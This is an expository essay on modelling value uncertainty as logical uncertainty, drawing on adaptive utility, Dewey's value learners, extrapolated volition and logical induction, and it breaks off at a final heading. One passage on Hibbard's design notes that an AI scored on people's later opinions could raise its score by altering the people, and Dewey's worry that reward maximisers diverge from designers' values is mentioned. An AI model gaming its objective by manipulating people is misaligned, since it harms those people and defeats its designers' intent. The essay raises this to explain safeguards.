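# Modelling value uncertainty as logical uncertainty

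## Utility, value uncertainty and the limits of the standard model

Value uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about how good outcomes are by its own standards. A person may be uncertain because she lacks some fact, as when she has never eaten a banana and does not know whether she would like one. She may also know every relevant fact but not yet have worked out what her standards imply in a particular case. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, handles missing facts well but has much more trouble with unfinished reasoning.

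Abram Demski works in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoning and choice, mostly with artificial agents in mind. He has proposed treating unfinished reasoning about values as a case of logical uncertainty, the kind a mathematician has about an unproved conjecture. On this view, reflecting on your values is something like running a long calculation, and your estimates of value change as it proceeds, even though you observe nothing new. Demski has sketched the proposal in a series of posts but has not proved that it works.

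### Credence, utility and expected utility

An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) defines this number in the usual way, as the price the agent considers fair for a bet that pays one unit if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 30p is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains has a credence of 0.3 in rain.

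Utility measures how strongly an agent prefers some outcomes to others. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. So an outcome with utility 0.6 is exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The 0 and 1 are conventions, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

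The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will come about if she performs the act. Suppose a traveller can take a train, which has a utility of 0.7 for her, or drive, which has a utility of 1 if the road is clear and 0.2 if it is jammed. If her credence that the road is clear is 0.6, driving has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so she should take the train. If a traffic report raises her credence to 0.8, the expected utility of driving rises to 0.84, so she should drive.

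The report changed her credences but not her utilities. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) objected that the usual theory lets a decision maker revise probabilities in light of new information but makes no provision for revising utilities.

### Uncertainty about one's own utility function

People learn about their own preferences. Houlding asks why anyone would test-drive a car if she already knew how much she liked it. To account for this learning, Cyert and DeGroot added an unknown parameter, θ, to the utility function. Each value of θ represents one complete ranking of the outcomes, and the agent assigns credences to these values as it would to possible states of the weather. Houlding calls θ the agent's "state of mind" and treats its true value as fixed and not something the agent can choose. Only the agent's beliefs about θ change, so on this reading the model describes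 discovering one's preferences rather than acquiring new ones.

His running example is a person buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples and no bananas. To add invented numbers, let an apple be worth 0.6 to her, and a banana 0.9 if she is a banana-lover and 0.2 if she is not. She gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so the banana's utility, averaged over θ, is 0.55. For a single lunch only that average matters, so she should buy the apple, just as she would if she knew that a banana was worth 0.55 to her.

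The doubt starts to matter over two lunches. Two apples give a total of 1.2. If she buys a banana first, and one taste settles the question, she gets 0.55 on average from the first lunch. At the second she has a banana if she liked it (0.9) and an apple if she did not (0.6), which averages 0.75. The total is 1.30, so she should try the banana first even though the apple looks better today. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. There is a little evidence that real shoppers behave this way. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases in 3,000 American households, in which a model of shoppers who try brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one of shoppers who only buy what looks best now.

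Unlike averaging over facts, averaging over candidate utility functions requires a common scale. The scale of a utility function is a convention, so doubling every utility in the banana-lover's column, making the banana 1.8 and the apple 1.2, leaves the banana-lover's preferences unchanged. But the average is now 1.0 for a banana and 0.9 for an apple, which reverses the advice for a single lunch. Houlding discusses a proposal by Boutilier, who assumes that all the candidates agree on the best and worst outcomes, so that these can be set to 1 and 0 for every candidate. Houlding thinks this assumption is stronger than necessary and constructs a common scale without it.

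Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied the same idea to artificial agents. He was arguing against plain reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a reward signal. According to the summary in GreaterWrong's *Value Learning*, his worry was that maximising specific rewards can come apart from maximising what the designers value. In place of a single utility function he gives the agent a pool of them, together with a rule that assigns each candidate U a probability given the interaction history h, which is the full record of what the agent has done and observed. In simplified notation, the agent scores an action a as

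V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

and takes the action with the highest score. The outer sum runs over the complete histories that might follow the action, each weighted by its probability. The inner sum averages the candidates' verdicts on that history. The weights in the inner sum are not the agent's present ones. As a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains, they are the weights the agent would hold if that future came to pass. An agent of this kind therefore takes into account that it will know more about its values later, much like the shopper with her first banana.

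The term P(U | h) depends only on the history. Two agents with the same rule and the same history must give U the same probability, even if one has thought for a second and the other for a year. An agent can therefore change this probability by tasting, asking or watching, but not by thinking.

### Logical uncertainty and logical omniscience

This problem also arises outside questions of value, where it is easier to see. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer that runs a known program. An observer might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and she has not done the calculation.

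Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical uncertainty. It concerns the state of the world, and she has to look at the coin to remove it. Her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty. It concerns what follows from things already given, and she can remove it by computing, without observing anything. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. It adds that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind.

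Ordinary probability theory requires the observer to assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Yet without a computer, about 0.1 seems right, since there are ten digits and she has no reason to favour any of them. The requirement comes from the law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The observer must then be at least as sure of the 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, which means a probability of 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives "not a 7" a probability of 1 and "a 7" a probability of 0.

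An agent divides a fixed amount of probability among the ways the world could be. A coin lands heads in some of these worlds and tails in others, so the agent can give each outcome a probability of one half. But each digit of π is the same in every possible world, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability has to be certain of the true digit before doing any arithmetic.

This result relies on an idealisation called logical omniscience, in which the agent already knows every consequence of what it believes. Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of revising credences on evidence, relies on it at its foundations. To use a piece of evidence, an agent needs to know how probable that evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true, and, as Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out, this means knowing what the hypothesis implies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates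 the idealisation with Alexei, a character who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do if he pressed a button.

Unlike Alexei, real people don't see everything that follows from what they know. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone offering £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most adults know, so by the rules of probability they should be confident of it, but they aren't. Chess is a more extreme case, because Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side has a winning strategy or both sides can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would therefore agree a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

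The idealisation can also lead to bad decisions when thinking uses up an agent's resources. The statistician Leonard Savage noted that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that Savage's puzzle is entirely general. He was among those who proposed loosening the law about implication, so that it applies only once the agent has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this leaves open the harder question of what probabilities the agent should have before it finds a proof, when it only suspects a connection. They developed logical induction to try to answer this question, and they call it a partial solution. Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining logic with probability among the major open problems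 of their field.

### One choice, two sources of doubt

Both kinds of doubt can produce the same number in the same decision. Suppose a museum trustee has money for one project. Option A is a reading scheme for local schools. She has thought it through and knows that it is worth 0.6 by her own standard. Option B is to buy a painting from its owner and return it to a family that claims it. By her standard, this is worth 1 if the family's claim is rightful and 0 if not, and her credence that it is rightful is 0.5. (Let 0 and 1 mean the same thing either way, so that the problem of scale does not arise.) The expected utility of B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she should choose A.

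In the first version, she has already worked out that, by her principles, the claim is rightful if and only if the family's grandfather sold the painting under threat. She does not know whether he did, but she could find out from a letter in an archive. The standard model can easily represent this. A decision theorist could describe her as having one utility function and an unknown fact, or as having two candidate utility functions that rank B differently, and the calculations would give the same result. When she reads the letter, her probability of 0.5 becomes 1 or 0.

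In the second version, she has read the letter and knows every other relevant fact, including who sold the painting to whom and under what pressure. She also has definite principles about inheritance, good-faith buyers and claims that lapse with time. These principles favour different answers, and she has not finished working out what they jointly imply. Assume that they do settle the matter, so that enough careful thought would bring her to a single answer. Further archival research would not help her.

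Her credence is still 0.5, and 0.6 is still more than 0.5. But the facts and her principles together now entail the value of B, just as the definition of π entails its digits, so the argument about the 7 applies. Ordinary probability theory assumes she has already worked out that value, so her credence must be 1 or 0, whichever is correct, rather than 0.5.

She could treat the verdict of her principles as if it were one more unknown parameter like θ, and give each possible verdict a probability of 0.5. This works for a single choice made on the spot, but not once she starts to reason further. Suppose that after half an hour she sees that, in cases like this one, the buyer's good faith always outweighs the passage of time. That should shift her credence somewhat, but Bayes' theorem revises credences on observations, and she has not made one. The patched model therefore has no rule for how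 far her credence should move. It also has no rule for how the 0.5 should fit with her credences about other claims that the same principles would settle and that she has only half worked out.

The remaining question is whether the second version can be modelled coherently. In a coherent model, an agent could hold a credence of 0.5 about what its own standard implies, revise that credence by computation alone, and have good grounds for choosing between A and B whenever it stopped computing.

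## The case for treating reflection as computation

Demski compares reflection to a long calculation. More exactly, the thesis is that an agent already has a written definition, a decision procedure or a set of standards that determines its values, and that reflecting means working out part of what this implies.

Let D be the definition and o a fully described outcome. Together they determine a value, V(o), but the agent may know both D and o without knowing V(o). The agent has only an estimate of V(o). Reflection can revise this estimate without new observations, and it doesn't change D.

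Suppose the trustee's standard is that the family's claim is rightful if at least three of five tests come out in its favour. She has not yet worked through any of the tests and treats each as an independent toss of a fair coin, so her credence in the claim is 0.5. The first test goes against the family. The claim now has to pass at least three of the remaining four, and the probability of that is 5/16, or about 0.31. The next two tests go the family's way, so the claim needs only one of the last two, and her credence rises to 0.75. If she has to decide then, returning the painting has an expected utility of 0.75, against 0.6 for the reading scheme. She should return the painting, although the scheme looked better when she started. She has learnt nothing more about the grandfather or the sale, and her standard has not changed.

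This example assumes away the hardest part. Real principles don't come as a list of five tests, and nothing so far justifies treating the unfinished tests as coin tosses. A theory of logical uncertainty has to supply the starting probabilities.

### Where the idea comes from

The thesis combines an idea about value with the idea that a probability can properly change through thought alone. The statistician I. J. Good called such probabilities "dynamic", and chess was one of his main examples. The rules already settle whether a position is won, yet a player's probability of winning it changes as she analyses. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) loosened a law of rational belief to allow such changes. Under the loosened law, finding a proof changes what a person ought to believe, much as an observation would.

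On one view of value, what someone really wants is what she would conclude she wants under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied this view to a very powerful AI, proposing that it should aim at whatever humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. His simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B, since he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

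Yudkowsky treats "thought faster" as an improvement separate from "knew more". His example is a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thinking, without being told anything new, she would see and prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. She wants the banana throughout, so the example shows only that thought can change how good a plan looks to someone, not that it can change her view of what is worth having. Yudkowsky does extend the point to ends when he writes that people may want things they wouldn't want to want if they knew more and thought faster.

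To find out what Fred would want, an AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". It takes in a description of Fred's brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and returns an account of his volition. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how it works ("something complicated"). But however it works, an AI could have the whole procedure and all its inputs and still not know the output until it had run the procedure.

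Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make a goal of this kind precise. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would identify it, rather than stating the goal itself. Christiano defines utility as the output of an idealised deliberation. He claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

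The short essay *Indirect decision theory* gives the motive for such definitions. Its author supposes that some utility function over possible worlds describes his preferences, but he doubts that it has a simple specification and doesn't know of one. So he defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. A machine given this definition and a complete model of the author would know exactly what it was meant to maximise, but not which worlds scored highly. It would be in the position of Good's chess player with regard to its own goal. Demski goes further in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a 2020 post that suggests treating utility itself as a logically uncertain quantity.

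### The argument from changing one's mind

The main argument for the thesis starts from the fact that people revise their values after hearing arguments that contain no new information about the world. For example, a health official might prefer a programme that will save 200 of 600 patients to one under which 400 of the 600 will die. When a colleague points out that 600 minus 200 is 400, she stops preferring one to the other, though she has learnt nothing about the patients or the treatment. The trustee's case is of the same kind but involves many more steps.

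A theorist who models the official using only empirical uncertainty might say that she discovered a hidden fact. She already knew all the facts about the patients, so it might be a moral fact. But this doesn't help much. Demski points out that on the usual picture of utility, any moral facts must be derivable from facts about the universe, and the official had not yet derived them.

A stronger argument that value uncertainty is empirical treats it as uncertainty about a person's own brain, specifically about what she will conclude if she thinks for long enough. She would then learn the answer by observing herself think. This is partly right for humans, who know little about how their own minds work. But an agent such as a computer program might have a complete description of its own workings. What it will conclude would then follow from what it already knows, so its uncertainty about that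 conclusion would be logical.

If the theorist gives up on hidden facts, he can call the official irrational. An ideal agent would never have ranked the two programmes differently, so her first ranking was a mistake and her second corrected it. That is a fair description of a slip in arithmetic, but it helps the trustee much less. Her credences of 0.5, 0.31 and 0.75 would all count as irrational, because a logically omniscient agent would have a credence of 1 or 0. The theorist has no grounds for saying that 0.75 is a better credence than 0.5 after three of the five tests, and the trustee needs to know which is better when she has to decide.

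The theorist can also say that the argument gave the official a new utility function, as a blow to the head might have done. The standard model allows this, and it may be the right account of some conversions. However, on this account it is hard to explain why anyone would look for arguments about what to value. By her present standards, a person should usually avoid an event that would replace them, since afterwards she would work towards something else. The trustee, by contrast, reflects because she expects to find out what her present principles require.

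Logical uncertainty can account for both women without positing a hidden fact, calling them irrational or supposing that their values changed. This makes it the best available model for cases like theirs, but it doesn't show that most real reflection is like theirs. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people from him. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. To change his mind, Fred has to learn that he is acting from hatred, which is an empirical discovery, and then apply his principle, which is a logical step. Ordinary reflection probably combines empirical discovery and logical reasoning like this most of the time.

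### How a mixture of utility functions collapses into one

The models of Cyert and DeGroot and of Dewey describe an agent with several candidate utility functions. If this agent can calculate its expected utility across the candidates, it is in the same position as an agent that knows its single utility function, even though it seems not to know its own values.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, supplies the premises needed to see this. All the information that an agent ever has about an outcome is the sequence of actions and observations that make up its history, so Hibbard identifies outcomes with histories. He adds that designers are free to assign values to histories in any manner they like. Now take Dewey's average over the candidates u, given a complete history h:

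U\*(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

Once the designer has chosen the candidates and the rule for weighting them, the right-hand side gives one number for each history. U\* is therefore a utility function, since a utility function is just an assignment of values to histories.

Suppose the trustee can consult an ethics panel before she acts. Returning the painting is worth 1 under one candidate, U₁, and 0 under the other, U₂. The reading scheme is worth 0.6 under both. Her rule gives U₁ a weight of 0.5 if she has heard nothing from the panel, 0.9 if the panel supports the family and 0.1 if it supports the present owner.

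| History | Weight on U₁ | Weight on U₂ | U\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, return the painting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Panel supports the family, return the painting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Panel supports the owner, return the painting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Any of the three, fund the reading scheme | as above | as above | 0.6 |

If she thinks the panel is equally likely to go either way, consulting it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, because she will return the painting if the panel supports the family and fund the scheme if it does not. Acting at once is worth 0.6, so she should consult the panel. An agent that has never heard of U₁ and U₂ and has the U\* column as its utility function would also arrive at 0.75 and make the same choice at every stage. This second agent has no doubt about its values, and its uncertainty about what the panel will advise is ordinary empirical uncertainty.

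The history is complete once the panel has reported, so nothing further can shift the remaining weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Returning the painting is worth 0.9 in that history. The weights may look like leftover doubt about values, but the rule gives the agent no way to act on that doubt.

U\* is mathematically a single function however hard it is to compute, but the collapse depends on the agent being able to compute it. Hibbard describes a comparable case about prediction, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's "universal AI". It predicts the future by averaging the predictions of every program that fits its observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. This average is well defined, but no machine can compute it, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. A designer could define the weights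 on candidate utility functions in the same way.

An agent with a function like that can't look up its values in a table, and even a computable function may take longer to evaluate than the agent has. Suppose the trustee's rule now gives U₁ a weight of 1 if her principles, applied to the facts in the history, favour the family, and 0 if they don't. U\* then assigns returning the painting a value of exactly 1 or exactly 0. She knows that she has one utility function and how it is defined, but she can't tell from the definition alone which of the two values it gives. After the collapse, she is no longer uncertain about which utility function she has, but she is still uncertain about the value it gives to returning the painting, and that uncertainty is logical.

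A defender of the standard model could try to restore the collapse by adding the agent's own thinking to its history, but would still need a theory of logical uncertainty to assign probabilities to the results of that thinking. Each line of working would count as an observation, and the weights could depend on it as they depend on the panel's report. But to decide whether thinking was worthwhile, the agent would need a probability for each possible result, and ordinary probability theory allows only 1 or 0 for the result of a fixed calculation.

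### What could reduce the uncertainty, and who could do it

The shopper has to taste a banana to settle her doubt, while the trustee has to think. The empirical and logical models also differ in who can help the agent. When a doubt is empirical, help comes from someone who has seen what the agent has not, and she usually has to take that person's word for it. When it is logical, a colleague who has read the same documents can point out a step she missed, and she can check the step herself. In principle, anyone with a copy of D and enough computing power could finish the whole calculation for her. Yudkowsky's scheme relies on this, since the AI does the extrapolating for Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and would need years of education before he could specify an AI. The AI would first need a copy of D, but Fred's standards are in his head, so an outsider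 has to start by observing him. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a complete readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of his mind.

The two models differ most clearly when an agent knows every empirical fact. A full physical description of the universe, including the agent's own brain, would remove all of its empirical uncertainty, including any about value. But logical uncertainty about value could remain as large as before, because the agent would still have to work out from the positions of particles how good the world is.

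This comparison would be hard to run on a person, because someone who sits and thinks still has memories and feelings that work rather like observations. With a computer program it is simple in principle. An experimenter could cut off all the program's inputs, let it keep running and see whether its estimates of value changed. A change would not be enough to establish the thesis, because a program whose values were merely drifting would pass the same test. The thesis also requires that the estimates be estimates of something fixed.

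### Is there anything fixed to compute?

Much psychological research on preferences suggests that people have no fixed standard to work out. Hibbard cites a survey of this research by Muehlhauser and Helm. In one set of experiments, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had turned down. Many of the men explained why they had chosen it. This shows that people's accounts of their standards are unreliable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write D down, but D could still exist. Hibbard's other points from the same literature are stronger evidence against a fixed standard. People have several value systems that conflict, their quick judgements can differ from their slow ones, and recent experience affects both. If a woman would judge an outcome good on Monday and bad on Tuesday, it isn't obvious which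 judgement her reflection is supposed to estimate.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that a fixed starting point and a fixed procedure are enough to make values definite, even if no finished set of values is stored anywhere. The digits of π were likewise definite before anyone computed them. Hibbard's own design for an AI that learns human values works this way. The AI first builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. To score a possible future, it takes the modelled person as she is when the AI begins to act, lets her explore a simulation of that future and asks her to rate it between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so she might give various answers. The AI averages these, weighted by probability, and then averages across all people. The modelled person may well be inconsistent from one day to the next, but each future still has a definite score, whether or not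 the AI has had time to compute it.

This reply deals with much of what Yudkowsky calls "spread", the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated volition. In his example, someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, which might depend on quantum randomness, on a determinate but unknown fact, or on a computation that is too hard to carry out. A procedure can average over the randomness, as Hibbard's does, and observation can settle the unknown fact. The hard computation is a clear case of logical uncertainty, so the thesis applies to it directly.

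Yudkowsky's "muddle", which covers self-contradiction, is more awkward. Suppose that if you got a banana tomorrow you would not want it, and if you didn't get one you would complain that you had wanted it. You would rank the two outcomes in opposite ways depending on which one happened, so "what you would want" does not pick out one ranking until somebody specifies which version of you to ask. Hibbard's procedure always uses the ranking of the person as she was when the AI started to act. He chose this for a separate reason, which was that an AI scored on what people would think later could raise its score by altering the people. Whatever the reason for the choice, the designer has added something that the person's own attitudes did not supply.

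The reply therefore assumes less than it first seems to, but it also proves less. Any deterministic procedure has a definite output, however arbitrary the procedure is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Someone could call that extrapolating Fred's volition, and an agent could be logically uncertain about the result, but the result would have nothing to do with what Fred values. So a fixed procedure gives an agent something to be uncertain about, but showing that it is the right procedure takes a further argument.

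Attempts to build that argument into the definition tend to raise the same difficulty. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and avoided "unrelated distortions of value". A reader asked how anyone could tell which distortions were unrelated. The reply appealed to the brain's higher-order decisions about what to value or how to decide, but people can be as unsure and inconsistent about those as about anything else. Yudkowsky would have the procedure take account of how people wish to be extrapolated, and even let it rewrite itself, but someone still has to choose the initial version. *On the limits of idealized values* includes this kind of circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with defining values by idealisation.

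How much this matters depends on the agent. Designers can write D into an artificial agent, which gives it a fixed object to reason about even if they chose D badly. For a human being, who has no such specification, the thesis is partly a bet that the reasonable ways of working out her standards would agree, at least on the question in front of her. The trustee can make that bet about one painting without making it about everything she values.

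## How logical induction assigns probabilities before proof

An agent with a written standard can treat "this outcome has a value above one half" as a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It then needs a credence in the claim and a way to revise that credence as it works. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction to supply both for mathematical sentences in general, using an idea from betting.

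Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that an agent whose credences break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is guaranteed to lose money. Ellery Eells pointed out that this test is too strict for an ordinary reasoner, because a bookie can beat her by knowing one logical fact that she doesn't. Suppose she will sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A bookie who knows from computing the digit that it is a 7 is sure to make 90 cents. Only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every such bookie.

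Garrabrant and colleagues require their agent to withstand only betting strategies that a computer can produce quickly. The agent may lose some money to these strategies, as long as its losses don't grow without limit.

### Sentences as shares

The set-up starts with a theorem prover that works slowly through the consequences of some axioms. Each day it adds to a finite list of proved sentences and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. In the trustee's case, the axioms would state her principles and the facts about the painting. The prover would list their consequences gradually, and it may take years to reach "the family's claim is rightful" or its negation.

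Every day, the agent publishes a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a credence of 0.75. The agent must buy and sell at its published prices.

The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader sees all the prices so far and places an order. For example, it might buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sell one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. A trader can sell shares it doesn't own, but it then owes $1 per share if the sentence turns out to be true.

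Traders face two restrictions. The time a trader takes to compute its strategy for day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵, which rules out 2ⁿ. Its orders must also vary continuously with prices, so a tiny price change never causes a jump in what it buys.

Most of a trader's shares will be in sentences that the prover hasn't settled. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the prover's current list true. Each labelling gives the trader a net worth. A trader exploits the prices if, across all days and all the labellings still open on each day, its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound.

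A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits, given a particular theorem prover. This condition is called the logical induction criterion.

A simple violation occurs if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible loss grows until the proof appears. From then on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents a day indefinitely.

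Traders can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose it proves "A or B" but will never prove or refute either A or B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At least one of A and B is true in every labelling consistent with what has been proved, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader can repeat the purchase for as long as those prices last. In a market that paid out only on proof, these shares would never pay anything. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that prices in such a market would reflect only whether a sentence is provable. Valuing shares by consistent labellings instead pushes the prices of a sentence and its negation towards a total of $1.

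### How to construct the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem prover of this kind. Their proof gives an algorithm that starts from the easy case of a single trader.

If the agent knows a trader's strategy, it can choose prices at which the trader won't trade. Suppose a trader orders 0.9 − p shares of a sentence priced at p dollars, so that it buys below 90 cents and sells above. If the agent sets the price at 90 cents, the trader does nothing.

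The agent needs the traders to be continuous, meaning that their orders change continuously with the price. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought a whole share whenever the price was below 50 cents, and sold one otherwise, would trade at every possible price. If its orders have to change continuously, there must be a price between one at which it buys and one at which it sells where it does neither.

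With many sentences, the agent has to find all the prices together, since a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit whichever sentences are true. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that limit the trader's possible gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the total gain over all days below $1.

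But the agent has to withstand every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many. The algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. It runs each program up to its limit and treats any program that hasn't returned a valid strategy by then as placing no order. This list includes every efficient trader, and the algorithm then merges them all into one.

The algorithm caps losses before combining the traders' orders, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down the copy's orders whenever they could take its losses beyond b. If the original trader would never have lost that much, the copy trades exactly as the original does. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the merged trader, so the weighted copies can't lose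 more than $2 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would gain without limit, and so would the merged trader. The agent sets its prices against the merged trader, as it did against the single one. The merged trader can't exploit these prices, so no efficient trader can. The calculation is finite each day, because only the first n traders on the list take part on day n.

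A small example shows what such a price represents. Imagine that there are only two traders and that neither is near the limit of its budgets. The first orders 0.9 − p shares in a sentence and the second orders 0.5 − p. Summed over all its copies, the first trader has a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/4, so the merged order is

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.5 − p) = 0.575 − 0.75p

This is zero when p is about 0.77, the price at which the first trader buys exactly what the second sells. The price is a weighted compromise between their opinions, like the odds in a betting market. If the second trader keeps losing on sentences of this kind, it will exhaust its budgets, smallest first, and affect later prices less and less.

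### What the criterion guarantees

The theorems below hold for any logical inductor, provided that the axioms are consistent and the prover eventually rules out every labelling that conflicts with those axioms. Pₙ(φ) denotes the price of sentence φ on day n.

The price of every sentence converges to a single limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60, for example, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues give this as the idea of the proof, and the full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with continuous ones.

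The limiting prices are also coherent, so they obey the ordinary laws of probability. If the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate limits. A sentence's price approaches 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it. So if the trustee's principles do settle the family's claim, its price will approach 1 or 0, whichever is correct. Unlike a logically omniscient agent, an inductor has to become certain only in the limit.

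It is easy to be right about provable claims in the limit. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 until a proof appears and then raise it to 1, and every theorem would end up at 1. This wouldn't help someone who has to decide before the proof. Demski published a more serious algorithm in 2012, whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say the main appeal of their own algorithm is that its probabilities become reasonable well before a proof is found.

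One result of this sort is provability induction. Suppose a program generates a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, producing φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If the sentences are refutable instead, it approaches 0. This holds no matter how quickly the lengths of the proofs grow.

Suppose, for instance, that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and that the axioms can prove this for each input, by running the program, but not in general. An inductor's price on day n for "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to $1 once n is large enough, even if the program needs centuries to finish on that input. If the prices fell short of $1 by a fixed margin infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect $1. Similarly, suppose an agent's standard gives every outcome of some easily described kind a value of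 at least 0.5, but each outcome takes years to evaluate. The agent would come to expect at least 0.5 from each new outcome of that kind before evaluating it.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust new ones he couldn't yet check.

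Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between sentences that remain unsettled. Suppose a program can efficiently write down groups of sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each group is true. The total price of group n on day n then approaches 1 as n grows. The same result holds for any linear constraint whose coefficients stay within a fixed bound. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of 3, even when nobody can tell which three are true. Individual prices may still change as proofs come in, but a rise in one has to be roughly offset by falls in others. This partly answers one complaint about the patched model of the trustee, which had no rule for making her 0.5 consistent with her credences about other half-settled questions.

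### When a price of one half is the right price

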